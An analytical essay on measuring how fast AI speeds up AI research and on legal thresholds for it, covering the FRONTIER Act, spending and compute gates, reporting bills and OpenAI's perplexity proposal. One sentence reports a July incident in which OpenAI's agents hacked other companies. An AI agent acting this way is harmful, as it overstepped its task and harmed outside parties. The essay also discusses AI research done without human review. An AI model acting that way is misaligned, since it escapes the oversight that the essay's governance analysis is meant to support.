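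But better definitions can't settle the factual question of how much AI contributed. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, as nostalgebraist suggests, AI's share could be too small to count as substantial under any reading. Most of the evidence that could settle this is confidential. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who draws a much more alarming conclusion from the report, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

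People disagree over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by early November mostly because they use different baselines and differ on whether to count expected progress. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on what caused the speed-up, so these choices explain much less of the disagreement about that.

### What happens after a crossing

The plans that Zinner lists for this threshold concern oversight and security, not speed. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, security research and risk reports with external review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them on its own.

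On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced measures that do affect speed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

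The waiting period slows research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 10% faster than its predecessor does, waiting 14 days sets research back by a little over one day, and waiting 90 days sets it back by eight or nine.

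## Legal thresholds and the denominators that suit them

Anthropic wrote its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed that threshold, but a law has to work on companies that would rather avoid it. None of the main AI laws uses an acceleration figure. They use size gates, which determine which developers a rule covers by absolute size, such as training compute or revenue.

### What the laws measure

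The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also identify large developers by revenue. A developer that doubles its rate of progress without crossing one of these thresholds takes on no new duties.

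A pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds research spending as a criterion. All three of its tiers require the developer to have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The dollar columns in the table below cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, report safety incidents |
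| Large | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Also publish a safety framework, pass a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Also hire a licensed outside verifier |

An earlier federal draft, from June, defined large developers only by annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers. The July bill would also restrict state rules, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. If Congress passed the bill, research spending would therefore become the main American threshold. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

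The idea of a spending threshold predates the bill. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed regulating developers instead of individual models or uses, with research spending as one possible trigger. A rule about developers doesn't depend on deciding which training run counts, and it can also cover what a company does with models it never releases, which is where agents speed up research.

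Spending also measures research more directly than the other thresholds do. Training compute leaves out experiments, and Epoch AI's breakdown for OpenAI suggests that final training runs took only about a tenth of the company's research compute spending in 2024. Revenue measures sales, so a laboratory that sells nothing could spend billions on research and stay below every revenue threshold. That includes the $50 million threshold in the FRONTIER Act, which a company must meet along with a spending threshold. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as worth $32 billion, would avoid the two higher tiers as long as its revenue stayed below $50 million.

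The bill also settles some of the accounting questions that make spending hard to compare. It counts money "paid or incurred", whether the company books it as an expense or an asset. A developer that bought $10 billion of chips for research would therefore reach the top spending level at once. If the developer could spread the cost over five years, only $6 billion would count over 36 months.

### A line at 1.5x

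Suppose a legislature also wanted a trigger for acceleration and set it at 1.5x a year. If the law measured progress per unit of research compute, per dollar or per unit of the composite input, the trigger would apply only to the talent-rich Developer B, although the compute-rich Developer A made ten times as much progress that year. If the law measured progress per researcher or without a denominator, the trigger would apply to both.

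The composite input is the best of these denominators for comparing how productively developers do research, because it removes the progress that comes from buying more chips and hiring more people. That same property makes it unsuitable for a legal threshold, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when a developer reaches it by spending more.

The measure used for a legal trigger should rise when risk rises. Outsiders should be able to verify it, and developers should find it hard to game. It should still work when AI does all the research, and legislators should be able to defend how it treats small and large developers.

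| Progress divided by | Rises with risk | Verifiable | Hard to game | Works at full automation | Defensible for small and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Partly | Mostly | No | No | Partly |
| Research compute | No | With inside access | Partly | Yes | No |
| Dollars | No | With audited accounts | Partly | Yes | No |
| Composite input | No | With inside access | Partly | Yes | No |
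| Nothing (per year) | Yes, for speed | With inside access | Partly | Yes | With a size gate |

AI's share of research work doesn't fit in the table because it isn't a growth figure. It would also be easy to game, since a company could lower it by having a person approve each step of an agent's work without reading much of it.

Whether a figure rises with risk depends on which risk is meant. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Automated research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and it could reduce human oversight. Progress per calendar year measures the first risk, but measuring the second requires knowing how much work happens without human review.

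Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes for Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, draws a similar line in *Iron Makes Iron*. "Weak recursion" means using AI as an input to better AI, much as smiths used iron tools to make more iron. "Strong recursion" means that AI plans and develops its successor on its own. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI and almost none of strong recursion. He wants laws that keep people in control. He does not want to ban weak recursion, but he thinks it justifies embedded evaluators, incident disclosure and audits at the largest companies. On this view, a legal threshold based on pace should trigger scrutiny, while prohibitions should depend on whether people still control the research.

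Undivided progress best matches the risk of speed, but it is hard to verify. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and still wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. A legal threshold of 1.5x falls inside that range, so a company that METR thought had doubled its pace could argue in court that it had not crossed the threshold. The result can also depend on the index used. Fist and colleagues report that, as of August, Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. A statute would therefore have to name the index or let a regulator choose it.

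The law would also have to fix the baseline. If each year's pace is compared only with the year before, a developer that speeds up 1.4x every year never crosses a 1.5x line, though after five years it is progressing 5.4 times as fast. A developer that doubles its pace and stays there crosses the line only in the first year. A fixed baseline avoids both problems. If the law took 15 points a year on a capability index as normal for everyone, roughly Anthropic's rate before October 2025, the 1.5x line would be 22.5 points a year, and Anthropic's recent 29 points would be well over it.

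### How developers would respond

Companies that publish acceleration figures to impress investors benefit from a small denominator. A legal threshold would partly reverse the distortions in these voluntary figures, because a company trying to stay below it would want a large denominator.

Staff numbers are the easiest denominator to inflate. Developer A tripled its output while growing from 1,000 to 1,200 researchers. To report growth of no more than 1.5x in output per researcher, it would need 2,000. Hiring another 800 at $1 million each would cost $0.8 billion, or about 6% of its $13.2 billion research budget, and the new hires would not have to contribute anything. Reclassifying 800 product engineers as researchers, or starting to count contractors, would be cheaper still.

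A developer near a spending gate gains by mislabelling research compute as product use, while one near a per-dollar trigger gains by mislabelling product compute as research. For example, if a developer's output doubled while its research spending rose from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, its output per research dollar would be 1.67x the earlier level. Moving $134 million of customer inference into the later research total would bring that figure just below 1.5x. Outsiders would struggle to notice if, like Anthropic, the developer didn't disclose how it splits its compute bill. A law that used both rules would make mislabelling in either direction riskier for a developer near the gate, but one far above it could still relabel product compute as research without that added risk.

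Developers have a similar choice in how they price tokens. Suppose a developer has $100 million of other research costs and runs agents that cost it $15 million, though customers would pay $100 million for the same work. If it counts the agents at cost in the first year and at list price in the second, its spending appears to rise from $115 million to $200 million with no change in the research. If output doubled over that period, output per dollar would appear to rise only 1.15x. The FRONTIER Act's wording, "paid or incurred", should prevent this, since developers don't pay list price for their own models.

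Relabelling and repricing distort a growth figure only in the year of the change. The next year's growth is measured from the inflated base, so the company has to inflate the base further or let its growth figure recover. An auditor could remove most of the effect by making the company restate the previous year's numbers with the new labels and prices.

Splitting a company is mainly a way around size thresholds. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending toward a developer's totals, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary owned directly by its parent, though a court might well reject that reading. The bill also creates a public registry and requires registered developers to disclose their beneficial owners, which *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes. But only developers in the large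 tier or above must register. If a company split itself into parts that each spent less than $1 billion and denied being affiliates, none of them would have to register, and the Department of Commerce might never see who owned them.

A trigger that isn't a ratio has no denominator to inflate, but a developer could still avoid it by delaying a model's completion or by putting less effort into internal tests than it could. Delay hurts the company and partly serves the law's purpose. Weak testing is the more serious problem because it hides progress without slowing it, and an outside evaluator would need access to unreleased models to detect it.

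### The small developer that a size gate misses

The argument against compute thresholds is that efficiency gains can make them obsolete. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train this year will take about 0.8 × 10^26 next year, which puts it below the American threshold even though it is no safer. Training on the answers of a better model has a similar effect, because the better model's training compute doesn't count toward the threshold.

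Developer B shows how far spending can diverge from progress. Suppose its output keeps doubling each year while its research spending grows by an eighth. In its sixth year it would make 96 units of progress, well above the 60 that A made in its second. But it would have spent only $1.9 billion over the three years to that point, less than a fifth of the FRONTIER Act's top spending level, which A reached within its second year. If both passed the revenue tests and had trained large enough models, A would have needed an outside verifier in its second year, while B would not need one in its sixth.

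This is a real gap, though B would at least be in the large tier from its third year, with a published framework and a yearly audit. Few developers double their output every year on nearly the same budget. B might also have borrowed much of its progress from developers already inside the gate, in which case the world has probably faced the same capability before. That is less reassuring if those developers kept the capability behind safeguards and B lets anyone download its models.

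The FRONTIER Act handles falling compute needs badly. It requires the regulator to review the gates at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but the regulator may only raise them. Cheaper hardware can justify raising a gate, because ordinary developers come to use more compute, but more efficient algorithms can justify lowering one. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can amend its threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. This gives officials more discretion and developers less certainty, but it lets the law cover a developer like B.

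Per-input figures would help regulators find such developers. Rapid growth in progress per dollar at a small company is a reason for a regulator to test its models, but the figures depend too much on luck for a law to impose duties automatically based on them.

### A gate followed by a measure of pace

These weaknesses are a reason to use the figures in sequence. The law would cover developers whose research spending is above a set amount, as well as smaller developers whose models reach a set level of capability. An outside review would begin when a covered developer's yearly progress on a common index exceeded a fixed baseline by a set margin. The developer would then report its staff, its compute by use, its research spending and the share of work done without human review, so that reviewers could work out what had caused the speed-up.

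A and B would both exceed a 1.5x pace, but their reviews would differ. A's output per accelerator didn't change, so reviewers would begin with its chip purchases and ask how long it could keep making them. B's composite figure was 1.79x, so they would consider whether agents, borrowed methods or luck explained it. Neither company could escape review by hiring people or relabelling compute, because reviewers would use the headcount and compute figures only after the review had been triggered.

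The consequence of crossing a threshold should match the quality of the measurement. An outside review is a proportionate response to a figure that could be 1.3x or 3x, because the company loses some time and confidentiality if the alarm is false. A compulsory pause would need stronger evidence. This design would also flag large developers that are only catching up with the frontier. That is defensible for a review, which could establish the cause, but would be harder to justify for a pause.

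Fist and colleagues discuss a partly similar idea when they ask how a government could "pace" AI research, a word from a July letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. They would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage any company that exceeded one to move staff and compute into safety research or into spreading existing AI. They leave open whether a threshold should depend on speed, and warn against rules that disadvantage more cautious developers. A trigger that compared each company with its own past could disadvantage them, because a company that had deliberately slowed down would have a low baseline and would cross the threshold merely by returning to its old pace.

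### Mandatory reporting

A government cannot determine from any size threshold how much of a developer's research AI is doing. SB 53 and RAISE require safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but Fist and colleagues point out that neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They say neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents hacked other companies.

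The AI Incident Reporting Act, one of two pending federal bills that go further, would require companies to report, among other things, an internal model that has shown unprompted that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This is close to an acceleration trigger, but the bill doesn't define "materially" with a number, and the test concerns what a model can do rather than how fast the company is progressing.

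The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would apply when a frontier developer signs an agreement with the government to have a model tested before release. On request, the developer would have to disclose how much AI had helped to develop the model. Officials could ask, for example, for metrics the developer keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much AI was used without human review, and the method behind that estimate. Testing would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research by itself. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, argues that the government now has no reliable way to track how fast these capabilities are accelerating inside companies.

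The bill doesn't specify a denominator. One company could report agent-workdays per researcher and another the share of its code that AI wrote, and officials couldn't compare the two. A company that kept no such metrics would have little to disclose beyond an estimate. MeriTalk reports a sponsor's assurance that participation would remain voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates, so companies could avoid the requirement by not signing.

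In its November report, OpenAI argued that the law should require AI laboratories to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. In a separate policy statement, it asked for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities, with shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Fist and colleagues would like companies to publish much of the same information, including changes in research staff and AI use, compute by task, and compute used for experiments designed by AI rather than people. But they oppose requiring this by law, and would limit compulsory public disclosure to information about how companies manage risk.

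The case for a mandate is stronger than they allow, because companies can change the definitions in voluntary reports, as OpenAI did with agent-workdays between September and November. A law could require the same few figures every quarter, with written definitions and restated past values. Companies would also have less reason to manipulate those figures if no penalty or extra duty depended directly on them.

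Writing the definitions would be hard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on the June blueprint that OpenAI cites for its reporting demand, objects that several duties depend on "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define. It also notes that a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. "Indicator of recursive self-improvement" is at least as vague, and a company that could choose its own indicators would choose flattering ones.

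### Perplexity as a common measure

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids the choice of denominator altogether. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests comparing developers by how well their base models predict text. A base model is a model after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The measure is

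log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, in a text of N tokens that it had not trained on. Lower is better, and a perfect score would be zero. The last column below converts the scores into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token (a geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

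| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

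A limit on perplexity is a fixed threshold, like a limit on spending or compute, but it applies to the model's performance instead of the resources used to build it. It needs no headcount, budget or baseline year, and it would work the same way at a laboratory with no human staff. It would also cover a small, efficient developer as soon as its models were good enough. Tenobrus, a METR employee whose personal view thezvi quotes, isn't sure that perplexity is the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

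The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step, drastically increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. Almost none of that progress would have counted toward a perplexity limit. A binding limit would give developers good reason to shift effort into those later stages.

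Comparing developers is also difficult. OpenAI's scores are for its own internal codebase, which other companies can't normally use. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its model on that same text, and because its model also divides text into tokens in the same way, the scores are directly comparable. Other developers use different tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested reporting bits per byte instead:

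bits per byte = log-perplexity × tokens ÷ (bytes × ln 2)

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token and an average token length of four bytes needs 0.29 bits per byte. One with a log-perplexity of 0.90 and an average of five bytes needs 0.26, so it predicts the text better despite its worse score per token. Converting to bits per byte corrects for differences in token length but not in training data. A developer that trained on less code would score worse on OpenAI's codebase even if its model were equally capable elsewhere, and a worse score is an advantage under a limit. The test would therefore need varied text, which outside evaluators would have to keep secret.

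It is also unclear where to set a limit. Nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Some of the text is unpredictable for any model, and nobody knows how much. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable score were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.40. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

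Perplexity can also be reported without a denominator, as the amount a developer's score falls each year. OpenAI's scores show a steep acceleration in 2026. The company attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, whereas METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but says that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Scores from Anthropic would help, and thezvi has called on the company to publish them, but securities rules may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.
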